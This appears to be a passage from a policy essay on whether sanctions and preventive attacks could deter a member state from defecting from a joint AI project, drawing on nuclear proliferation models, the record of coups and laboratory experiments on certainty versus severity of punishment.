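Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state trying to build a bomb and a rival that can attack before the state succeeds. The programme has two stages. In each period, the state has a probability ε of completing the first stage and a probability λ of completing the second once it reaches that stage. The rival has a probability σ of learning which stage the programme has reached.

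The rival attacks immediately if it finds the programme in the second stage, but can safely wait if the programme is still in the first. If it learns nothing, it grows more suspicious, and after enough periods without news it may attack on suspicion alone. Attacking makes sense only if the bomb would shift the balance of power enough to justify a war.

After i periods without news, the rival's estimate of the chance that the programme has reached the second stage is

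A / (1 + A), where A = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε)

The table applies this formula to two programmes.

| Periods without news | Hard final stage (ε = 20%, λ = 10%) | Easy final stage (ε = 10%, λ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% |
| 3 | 43% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 26% |
| Long-run limit | 100% | 44% |

When the final stage is easy, a lack of news is partly reassuring, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. The model assumes everyone would learn of a finished bomb at once. Partners in a joint AI project could not rely on this, because a defector could finish a powerful system and keep it secret.

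Better monitoring can lower or raise the programme's chance of success. For the programme with the easy final stage, doubling σ from 30% to 60% cuts that chance from 45% to 29% if the rival attacks only when it finds the programme in the second stage. But if the rival attacks after a single period without news, the same improvement raises the chance from 2.7% to 4.3%, because the rival learns more often that the programme is still in its first stage, which gives the programme more time.

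The state in this model always tries to build the bomb when there is no agreement. Its rival does not punish early work and, before the bomb exists, offers the state only enough to make peace as good as war, so the state loses little if it is attacked. A member of a joint AI project that received large benefits would have much more to lose. Its partners would also have more reason to act early, because in the model a larger shift in power makes the rival attack sooner.

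### When states have attacked

To test the model, Bas and Coe combined records of preventive attacks with US intelligence estimates of how long each programme would take to succeed. They classed a programme as nearing success if the low end of the estimate's most likely range was four years or less. They added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Israel's 2007 strike on Syria to an existing list of attacks, and removed the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because those were mainly meant as punishment.

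According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the chance of a preventive attack in peacetime was about 6% when a nuclear weapons programme seemed close to success and 1.9% when it seemed far from it. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the programme seemed close to success.

Each of the 219 cases the review mentions is probably one year of a programme, since Bas and Coe study only about two dozen programmes. On that reading, a programme that seemed close to success for four years faced about a 22% chance of attack, compared with 7% for one that seemed far from it. Attacks became more likely as programmes neared success, but most programmes that got close were not attacked.

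The best-known raids don't fit the pattern. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Bas and Coe class both programmes as far from success at the time. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that each country had one main facility, so a single raid could set the whole programme back. Waiting would have let Iraq and Syria spread their work across more sites. The partners in a joint AI project might likewise do better to act while a defector still depends on one large data centre.

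A rival that waits may also miss its chance. By 2001, American analysts had concluded that North Korea had had nuclear weapons since the mid-1990s. In Bas and Coe's data, the United States therefore never saw North Korea as nearing success between 1995 and its first test in 2006. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) argues that the United States held back from a preventive war against the Soviet Union partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb than they did. They tested their first in 1949.

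Whether a state's nuclear programme is attacked depends on politics as well as timing. Fuhrmann finds that all the states attacked before they had nuclear weapons were undemocratic, and that a history of violent conflict made an attack more likely. He says an American attack on Britain's programme in the early 1950s would have been unthinkable.

### Attacks on mere suspicion

Bas and Coe focus mainly on uncertainty about a programme's progress. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider uncertainty about whether a programme exists. If a rival can see every attempt to build a bomb, the threat of preventive war deters the attempt without a fight. If some attempts could go unseen, a state may be tempted to build a bomb in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

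One of Debs and Monteiro's main results is that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state that has no nuclear programme. Suppose a state would lose 10 units if a hostile rival got the bomb and 2 if it fought a preventive war. If a secret programme would be sure to succeed, attacking is worthwhile once the state sees more than a 20% chance that one exists. If better weapons reduce the loss from war to 0.5, the threshold drops to 5%, and as many as 19 out of 20 attacks could hit a state with no programme.

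The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 has been used to illustrate the theory that a state may attack a rival it wrongly suspects of building nuclear weapons. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and later obstructed inspectors, and the US government argued that it was too dangerous to wait for proof of a new one. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991. The case shows how such a mistake can happen, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the United States had other motives for the war.

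False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less valuable. In the earlier worked example, a 25% chance of losing 0.8 to a false accusation would lower the ceiling on deterrence from 33% to 27%, as much as a 20% chance that a partner secretly wins would. Members therefore have a reason to want inspections that can prove their innocence.

### Sanctions before a programme starts

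Sanctions on nuclear programmes have a poor reputation because most of the states the United States has punished continued their programmes. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the main effect of sanctions does not show up in this record. Miller combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

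The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring them and the United States began to impose them regularly. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The threat works best on states that depend on the United States for trade and security, because they have the most to lose.

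This creates a selection problem. Imagine that 20 states are interested in nuclear weapons and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps 14 of the 15 from starting a programme. The other one starts, then stops when the United States imposes sanctions. The five independent states start and continue despite sanctions. A researcher who looked only at the six sanctioned states would find one success, a rate of 17%, although American policy had changed the behaviour of 15 of the 20 states.

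Sanctions do not explain every programme that never began, since many governments would not have started one anyway. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* notes that nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since, which fits Miller's account. But the decline could also be due to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, and to the tighter export rules that nuclear suppliers adopted after India's 1974 test.

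A state that relies on American protection has more to lose from sanctions but also less need for a bomb, so its restraint is ambiguous evidence that sanctions deter. In the terms used for AI bids, dependence may lower the value of success as well as increase the sanction. Reviewers in a roundtable hosted by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, nevertheless found Miller's case for sanctions largely convincing.

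A joint AI project could create this kind of dependence by giving its members models and chips that they could not easily replace. If the threat of exclusion deterred most members, the few that defected would be those that needed the project least or valued success most. Sanctions would probably work badly on them, but that would not mean the threat had been useless.

### How pressure on six programmes ended

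The outcomes of six programmes broadly support Miller's argument about dependence.

| State | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American threats to its alliance and nuclear power financing | Stopped in the 1970s |
| Taiwan | American pressure on its nuclear work and security ties | Stopped in the 1970s, resumed in secret, stopped again in 1988 |
| Libya | Long sanctions, a seized shipment and fear of attack | Gave up in 2003 |
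| India | Sanctions after its 1998 tests | Kept its weapons; the US lifted most sanctions by 2001 |
| Pakistan | An aid cutoff in 1990 and sanctions after its 1998 tests | Kept its weapons; the US lifted many sanctions in 2001 |
| North Korea | UN sanctions from 2006 | Kept its weapons under continuing sanctions |

South Korea and Taiwan are apparent exceptions to the finding that sanctions don't stop programmes under way. Both had started before the American threat of sanctions became credible, so it had not yet discouraged dependent states from trying. South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. An agreement to stop is worth much less if nobody can check that the work has ended. Taiwan's first halt did not last, and the United States secured a second one after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official, who had been informing the CIA, fled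 to the United States in 1988.

Libya's decision to give up its programme is harder to explain by sanctions alone, because it had already lived under them for years, largely over its support for terrorism. The decision came nine months after the invasion of Iraq and two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya the following year. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. After a failed bid, a defector from a joint AI project might likewise refuse lenient terms if it did not trust its former partners to leave it alone afterwards.

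The sanctions on India and Pakistan ended even though neither country gave up its weapons. The United States began waiving some sanctions within months of the tests and lifted most of the rest after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and wanted closer ties with India. North Korea had much less to offer the countries punishing it, so they lost little by keeping their sanctions in place. They could not isolate it completely, because China continued to trade with it.

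### Sharing technology with a future rival

Two other programmes come closer to a broken joint project, because the states involved had shared nuclear technology.

Britain and Canada took part in the American wartime bomb project, but in 1946 the United States passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Being cut off encouraged Britain to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. It later tested a hydrogen bomb too, and the success of its programme helped it regain close nuclear cooperation with the United States in 1958. A joint AI project could face the same problem if it cut off a member with the skills to continue alone, especially one that did not think it had done anything wrong.

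India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States later restricted its own. Losing foreign technology slowed India's nuclear power industry but did not make India give up the option of a bomb. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to resume civilian trade with India, although it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

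India's partners excluded it for decades, as they had threatened, before they relented. That was a substantial sanction, but a government planning a bid for decisive advantage could reasonably hope that its own exclusion would also end.

### Iran

Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons and has not produced one, but other states have punished it for its nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Over 12 days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

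The attacks did great damage, but outsiders now know less about what remains. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding renewed access because nobody had verified Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

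In Bas and Coe's model, this loss of access lowers σ. The programme may be further from success than before, but its rivals are less likely to get evidence that they can safely wait. Sabotage of an AI programme could have the same drawback if the defector responded by expelling inspectors and spreading its chips across hidden sites.

Diplomatic pressure has not settled the dispute either. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). In December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a proposed 3% ceiling on enrichment and said that no binding international agreement sets such a ceiling (Press TV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right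 to enrichment*, 2026).

Governments elsewhere could draw opposite lessons from the war with Iran. It shows that the United States and Israel will use force against a nuclear programme they fear, which could discourage a state from starting one. But they have attacked Iran, which has no known bomb, and not North Korea, which has tested several. A state that had already started a programme might conclude that it would be safest to finish quickly.

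### Whether success ended punishment

No state has lost its nuclear weapons to an attack or an embargo. South Africa gave up its arsenal voluntarily as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. But having the bomb does not rule out being attacked. As Fuhrmann recounts, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991, though they missed by a wide margin.

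Economic punishment has lasted longer in some cases. Most sanctions on North Korea date from after its first test, and they have cut off much of its legal trade. India and Pakistan got most of theirs lifted within about three years. Israel has faced no comparable sanctions, partly because it has never officially admitted having the bomb and is a US ally. A successful programme has protected states from invasion more reliably than from sanctions.

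Sanctions that could still hurt an AI defector after it succeeded would raise the ceiling on deterrence, as would Manheim's idea of an AI that punishes its makers. In the worked example, a guaranteed loss of 0.8 for the winner would raise the ceiling from 33% to 45%. If the defector thought the partners had only a 50% chance of imposing that loss, the ceiling would be 38%.

The partners could count on an embargo only if the defector still depended on foreign trade after gaining its lead, as North Korea did after building its bomb. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to partial success, such as a lead that protects the defector from military attack but not from an embargo, than to decisive advantage.

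### Why an AI bid could be harder to deter

A state's first nuclear weapons mainly protect it. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* notes that nuclear weapons don't prevent states from fighting conventional wars over issues that do not threaten their existence. India and Pakistan fought one in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons, yet it could not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

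In Bas and Coe's model, a state that gets the bomb can demand better terms from its rival, but the two keep bargaining. A government that expected AI to give it lasting control over its rivals would expect to gain much more. Sanctions that stopped South Korea from seeking a bomb might not have stopped it from seeking that kind of control.

Nuclear programmes also gave other states years to respond. They needed reactors or enrichment plants, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide completely. In Bas and Coe's data, even a programme "nearing success" could be four years away from it, while the response windows in Gan's model of an AI agreement last a year at most. A campaign like the one against Libya would be too slow to stop a bid that could succeed within months.

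Nuclear sanctions have relied heavily on the United States, which had military and economic ties with many of the states it wanted to deter. ISSF's roundtable questions how well such a policy can survive changes of government, citing President Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A joint AI project would face a harder problem if the United States were a potential defector, because no other state has had comparable leverage over that country.

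## The record of coups

Nuclear weapons have not reliably protected states from sanctions, but officers who seize a government usually escape its courts because they now control them. If the coup fails, those courts can sentence them to prison or death. Coups therefore resemble a defector's gamble more closely than nuclear programmes do, and there have been hundreds of them.

### Tullock's account of joining a revolt

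The economist Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, set out what one person can expect from joining a revolt. The terms, with the letters changed here for clarity, are:

- G, the value to that person of the better government that a successful revolt would bring;
- p, the chance that the revolt succeeds without that person;
- Δ, how much that person's help raises the chance;
- R, the private reward for taking part if the revolt succeeds, such as a post in the new government;
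- F, the private penalty for taking part if it fails;
- j and J, the chance of injury and the cost of the injury;
- E, the "entertainment value" of taking part.

Someone who stays at home still enjoys the better government if the revolt succeeds, so staying is worth pG. Joining is worth:

(p + Δ)(G + R) − (1 − p − Δ)F − jJ + E

One person hardly affects the outcome of a mass uprising, so Δ is close to zero and G can be ignored. Joining is then worthwhile only if pR + E exceeds (1 − p)F + jJ. Tullock did not expect E to outweigh serious danger. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) quotes the remark that "people are willing to take some risks for the fun of it", but not severe ones.

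Most people would therefore stay at home however much they disliked the government. According to *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015), Tullock thought the real danger to dictators came from senior officials, who can affect the outcome and expect high office if they win.

The penalty for failure, F, is multiplied by the probability of failure, 1 − p, so it matters less as success becomes more likely, just as a sanction on a failed AI bid does. *Incentives to Revolt* (Tuncer 2010) describes a version by the sociologist James Coleman that also includes the probability r that a failed rebel is punished. The expected penalty is then r(1 − p)F, where r plays the same role as the credibility of the partners' threat.

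For the leader of a coup, without whom nothing would happen, a better government is part of the prize. If R includes everything the leader would gain and we ignore injury and entertainment, the break-even odds are:

p* = rF / (R + rF)

This is the one-decision formula applied to an officer who loses nothing if a failed coup goes unpunished, and it has the same ceiling. If the officer values ruling the country three times as much as their present life, even certain execution cannot deter a coup that has a better than one in three chance of success.

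### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the most widely used count. It includes only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the head of government. In October 2024, Powell and Thyne's updated dataset listed 491 attempts, of which 245 (49.9%) had succeeded. Later attempts, including successes in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failures in Benin and Niger, are too few to change the rate much. Powell and Thyne warned in August 2026 that substantial revisions to the data were coming.

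The average hides large differences between countries. Nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti, but none of 13 did in Venezuela.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies between 1945 and 2023. The success rate is 56% if we leave out the conspiracies and 44% if we count them as failures.

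None of these figures is an estimate of the odds that an AI bid would succeed. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a much lower bar than decisive advantage.

### What happens to failed plotters

Most leaders of failed coups survive, according to *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, a TPM article by political scientists who have documented the fates of hundreds of them. Some die in the fighting, as Christian Malanga did in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024. Others face execution or long prison terms. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months for plotting to stay in power after losing an election.

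The article cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators receive relatively light punishment. Governments often demote or dismiss these conspirators without a trial, or send them abroad so that their supporters are less likely to organise.

Governments sometimes spare people who took part in a failed coup because punishing them all would do the state too much harm. After Spanish officers stormed parliament in February 1981, the surrender agreement spared attackers below the rank of lieutenant from trial. The Catalan newspaper Ara quotes Alberto Oliart, then defence minister, as warning that Spain would have no army left if it condemned them all. Partners in a joint AI project might be lenient towards a failed defector for a similar reason.

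Leniency is risky because failed plotters can seek power again. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979 and took power in another the following month. Hugo Chávez went to prison for a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidential election six years later. TPM reports that failed leaders who escape punishment are more likely to make a political comeback.

Failed coup plotters are easier to punish than a failed AI defector would be. Plotters who never gained power have no office to cling to when threatened with trial. A state whose AI bid had failed would still have its territory, its army and probably its data centres.

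### Why attempts continue

People keep launching coups although about half fail and failure can mean death. If plotters judge their odds correctly, none of them acts below their own break-even odds, so a 50% success rate implies that the break-even odds of those who tried averaged at most 50%. Break-even odds that low are plausible for someone who expects a large prize or a light punishment, or for an officer who expects to be purged anyway and so has little to gain from staying loyal. Other plotters may overestimate their chances.

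Not everyone is motivated by private gain, either. Courtois and colleagues note that early in 1917 Lenin doubted that older revolutionaries would live to see the decisive battles. A penalty that matters only to people who hope to enjoy power will have less effect on someone who already expects to die for the cause.

But continued attempts don't show that penalties fail to deter. As with sanctions on nuclear programmes, the record leaves out anyone the threat deterred from starting. Even the Cline Center's 205 conspiracies include only those that were discovered, and the authorities may have stopped many of them before the plotters could change their minds.

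Suppose 100 groups of officers want to seize power, with odds of success spread evenly between 0 and 80%. Each group knows its own odds and acts only if they exceed the break-even odds, which are the same for every group.

| Break-even odds | Groups that try | Success rate | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no penalty) | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 20% | 75 | 50% | about 38 |
| 40% | 50 | 60% | 30 |
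| 60% | 25 | 70% | about 18 |

Harsher penalties raise the success rate of attempted coups, because they deter the least promising plots first. The observed rate of about 50% could therefore mean that punishment has deterred a quarter of all plots, or that it has deterred none and plots have better odds of success than the first explanation assumes.

The table also suggests a limit on what punishing failure can do. Compared with no penalty, a penalty that raises the break-even odds of success to 40% halves the number of attempts but cuts the number of successful coups by only a quarter. Sanctions in a joint AI project would have the same limit if they deterred mainly the members whose bids were likely to fail anyway.

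### Penalties for successful coups

Foreign governments can punish plotters who win by suspending the country from international bodies, cutting aid or refusing to recognise the new rulers. Such penalties matter most when a coup is likely to succeed, which is when punishment for failure matters least. If a coup has an 80% chance of success, a penalty of 1 that winners are certain to face reduces its expected value by 0.8, while the same penalty for losers reduces it by only 0.2.

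The Organisation of African Unity banned coups in July 2000 and adopted sanctions against governments that came to power through them. Its successor, the African Union (AU), has continued the policy. *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état* (2014) counts 88 successful coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012:

| Period | Successful coups | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
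| 1990 to July 2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| July 2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |

The paper credits the AU's policy with a significant part in the decline, along with regional organisations, international partners and other factors. A comparison over time cannot separate these causes. The Cold War ended and multiparty elections spread in the 1990s, before the ban. The fall after 2000 could also be partly chance, since with numbers this small, a drop at least as large would occur about one time in ten even if the underlying rate had not changed. The counts cover only successful coups, so they don't show whether attempts fell.

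Western aid may also have deterred coups. Marinov and Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups since 1991 had led to competitive elections, and that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them. They suggest that pressure to hold elections also helps explain why coups became rarer, since officers have less to gain from seizing power if they must soon put it to a vote. But the evidence is about what happens after a coup, so it supports a deterrent effect only indirectly.

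### The return of coups in Africa

The decline did not last. In 2021 Africa had the highest number of successful coups since 1999 and the highest number of attempts since 1991, according to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation. Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers took power at least eight times in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. That is more than three times the yearly rate from 2000 to 2012.

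ISS Africa's *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* notes that the AU has suspended every country that has had a coup since 2003 except Chad. It argues that sanctions worked until 2019, but the later coups suggest either that suspension was never a large enough penalty or that something else changed, such as the spread of jihadist violence in the Sahel.

Researchers disagree about whether the AU is too inconsistent. ISS Africa's *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* argues that the AU weakened its deterrent by punishing soldiers while staying silent about presidents who rewrote constitutions to stay in office. Regional blocs have also undercut the AU. In December 2022 the East African bloc IGAD lobbied it to readmit Sudan before civilians had returned to power, which the Wilson Center, an American research institute, says makes the AU's penalties less credible.

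Hosoi examined coups since 2007 in *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025) and found that the African Union rarely imposed sanctions when a coup was not purely military. It lifted sanctions after an election or a transition led by civilians.

If Hosoi is right, plotters can predict both the penalty and how to end it. The AU readmitted Egypt in 2014 and Gabon in 2025 after the men who had led their coups won presidential elections, although its charter bars coup leaders from standing. A temporary suspension is a small penalty compared with the gain of years in power. If a joint AI project readmitted a successful defector once it had held talks or signed a new agreement, its members would learn that the penalty for defection was also temporary.

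Supporters of suspension reply that it has purposes besides deterrence. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2021) points out that suspension usually brings more contact with the country, because the AU sends mediators and fact-finding missions. Suspension could be worthwhile if it shortened the crises that follow coups, even if it prevented no coups.

#### Niger and Guinea-Bissau

Successful plotters can outlast outside penalties, as they did in Niger. After the coup of July 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to use force. It lifted most of its economic sanctions the following February, while the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, was still a prisoner. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso then left the bloc.

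On 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers fought for several hours in Niger's capital against forces loyal to the government. Russia said its troops had helped to defeat them, according to allAfrica's *All of Africa Today* (2026). A foreign patron can thus replace some of what a government loses to a penalty. New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026) reported that the head of the AU condemned the mutiny. The AU, which opposes coups, was therefore defending a government that had come to power through one.

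A year after the November 2025 coup in Guinea-Bissau, the military rulers had postponed the promised elections indefinitely, according to *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026).

These cases show that penalties often fail to reverse a coup. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because they leave out officers elsewhere who considered a coup and decided against it. Still, those officers can see that Niger's rulers have kept power for more than three years, and they are likely to expect less from future sanctions.

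### How an AI bid differs from a coup

The penalty for failure is a stronger deterrent because a coup needs other people to join. In Apolte's model, officers become disloyal if they expect enough of their colleagues to do the same. Suppose the boldest officer would lose as much if punished as they would gain from joining a successful coup, and the most cautious would lose twice as much as the boldest. Suppose also that the government has a 90% chance of surviving if nobody in the group turns against it. By Apolte's formula, a coup gathers support only if officers expect more than 57% of the group to join. If the penalty doubles, they must expect more than 75%.

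Followers are also easier to deter than leaders because each adds only a little to the chance of success. In *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, Leeson models mutinies on eighteenth-century British merchant ships, most of which had a crew of 13 to 17. A sailor joins if his help raises the chance of success by at least (1 − ρ)φ/α, where ρ is the chance of success if everyone joins, φ is how bad the punishment would be for him, and α is how much he values being rid of the captain. If ρ is 80% and φ equals α, his help must add at least 20 percentage points. If the punishment is twice as bad, his help must add at least 40, which few sailors could do alone.

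A government does not need other states to join its bid for decisive advantage, so sanctions on it would lack this extra effect. It would need the help of its own researchers and officials, but they could expect their government to protect them if the bid failed.

Coup leaders also risk their own lives. The leaders of a state that lost a bid for decisive advantage might stay in office while their citizens suffered under an embargo, so a sanction could be severe for the country but mild for the people who chose to defect. Partners could freeze those leaders' personal assets or bar them from travelling, but both penalties are much milder than execution.

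Outside penalties on coups depend on the new rulers' need for foreign recognition. According to an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, recognition lets rulers borrow in their country's name and sell its natural resources, which makes seizing power more attractive. Other governments can make it less attractive by withholding recognition. A defector from a joint AI project would already be a recognised government with access to loans and trade, so its partners would have to cut off that access. If its bid for decisive advantage succeeded, it might no longer need foreign loans or trade.

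## Laboratory experiments and simulated AI races

The deterrence condition multiplies the size of a sanction by the chance that the partners impose it. If governments reason this way, doubling the sanction makes up for halving the chance that the partners impose it. Experimenters can't test this on governments, but they have tested it on people playing for small sums of money.

### Certainty and severity

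In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) gave 139 University of Queensland students 30 chances to obey or break a regulation. Obeying cost a fixed amount, and breaking it risked an inspection and a fine. The students took home about 30 Australian dollars each. Friesen varied the chance of inspection and the size of the fine while keeping the average fine the same.

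Large, unlikely fines usually deterred more than small, likely ones. Friesen made ten comparisons in which breaking the rule paid more on average than obeying it. In six, compliance fell significantly as inspections became more likely and fines smaller. Two showed no significant change, and compliance rose in the other two, significantly in one.

Risk aversion can explain this. Suppose obeying costs $5, and breaking the rule carries either an 80% chance of a $5 fine or a 20% chance of a $20 fine. The average fine is $4 in both cases, but someone who risks the $5 fine can never end up worse off than someone who obeyed, while someone who has to pay the $20 fine ends up $15 worse off. In a separate set of lottery choices, 83% of Friesen's students were risk-averse and 4% were risk-seeking. The more risk-averse students also obeyed more often.

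The earlier calculations already account for a government's attitude to risk, but partners who measured a sanction in money would miss its effect. With a relative risk aversion of 1.4, the figure in the US guidelines mentioned earlier, a one in four chance of losing 40% of national income is about a third worse than a certain loss of 10%.

In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) let high school and college students anonymously steal real money from each other. The students stole less when the penalty or the chance of getting caught was higher, and the chance of getting caught mattered more when the penalty was bigger. The deterrence condition predicts this, since better detection adds little if the penalty is trivial.

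Uncertainty about the penalty can also deter. In a laboratory game about speeding, players earned $1.00 for a fast trip and $0.60 for a slow one. Speeders faced either a one in three chance of a $0.90 fine or a two in three chance of a $0.45 fine, so the average fine was $0.30 in both cases. Players sped less when they did not know which penalty applied. They were also much more likely to speed when the penalty they had voted for was in force, so sanctions may deter less in a joint project whose members negotiate their own.

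Secrecy about inspections is a less reliable deterrent. In another game, players did not know how the police had divided their monitoring between two roads. They avoided these roads when total monitoring was high but were drawn to them when it was low. Partners with few inspectors might therefore encourage cheating by hiding where they inspect.

In Friesen's game and the speeding game, a rule-breaker who escapes detection keeps the gain, much as a successful defector would. But the gain is a few dollars, and the player can still be fined in the next round. An experimenter could change the repeated game described earlier so that each defection has a chance of outright victory, which would end all later punishment, and see whether players defect at the odds the model predicts.

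### Why studies of crime disagree

Research on actual crime suggests the opposite. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice, in a bulletin based on a 2013 essay by Nagin, says that even draconian punishment does little to deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

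One possible reason is that criminals like risk more than students do. Friesen describes an experiment by Block and Gerety in which students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. But when Block and Gerety measured attitudes to risk separately, using hypothetical choices, they found no difference between the groups.

Knowledge and timing may matter too. Players in a laboratory know the exact odds and fines, but a burglar may not know that a sentence has risen from five years to ten. The extra years are also far away, while arrest and disgrace are immediate. These factors cannot be the whole explanation, because players who liked risk still did not behave quite as the theory predicts in an experiment designed to exclude both delay and stigma. Certainty deterred them more than severity only if the offence lost money on average.

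The crime data have weaknesses too. Places with more crime may hire more police, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Researchers also have to estimate the risk of punishment from past records, and their estimates may not match what offenders believed.

A government would probably study the sanctions before defecting, so ignorance of the penalty should matter less than it does for burglars. But the members most likely to attempt a bid are those that tolerate risk and are optimistic about their chances. They may therefore resemble offenders more than students, which is a reason to spend on detection before making an already severe sanction harsher.

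### A small chance of a very large prize

A bid for decisive advantage may offer a small chance of an enormous gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory from experiments on risky choices. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. They estimated in 1992 that a typical participant treated a 5% chance of a gain as if it were about 13%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 71%.

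The table shows how the break-even odds change if a government weights its chance of success this way but otherwise calculates as in the earlier worked example.

| Value of success (staying = 1) | Sanction | Break-even odds with accurate weighting | Break-even odds with Kahneman and Tversky's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 9% | 2.5% |
| 3 | Certain and total | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | Certain and total | 10% | 3% |

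People judge probabilities fairly accurately at odds of around one in three, so the distortion hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal when the prize is so large that even poor odds are tempting. A government that valued success ten times as much as membership might then make a bid with a 3% chance of success, even if it would lose everything by failing.

People overweight small chances mainly when they are told the odds, and often underweight them when they learn the odds from repeated trials. Governments have no experience of bids for decisive advantage, so they would have to rely on their advisers' estimates, which makes overweighting the more likely error.

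### Falling behind

People also take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one hypothetical choice from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble.

Whether a member sees an outcome as a loss depends on what it thinks it is entitled to. By the 1992 estimates, people feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less. Suppose a state has 1 unit of power as a member, 3 if it defects and succeeds, and none if it fails and is punished. If it regards its present share as normal, it sees failure as a loss and needs a 55% chance of success before it will defect. If it thinks it deserves all 3 units, membership already feels like a loss, and a 30% chance is enough.

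The partners should therefore worry most about a member that is losing ground or thinks the project has cheated it of its rightful lead. This fits the AI race experiment mentioned earlier, in which participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often. A generous share of the benefits could make a member more cautious, unless it comes to see even that share as too small.

### Overconfidence

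Overconfidence inflates a government's estimate of its chance of success but leaves the break-even odds unchanged. If a government overstates its chance by half, it will think it has reached break-even odds of 33% when its true chance is 22%.

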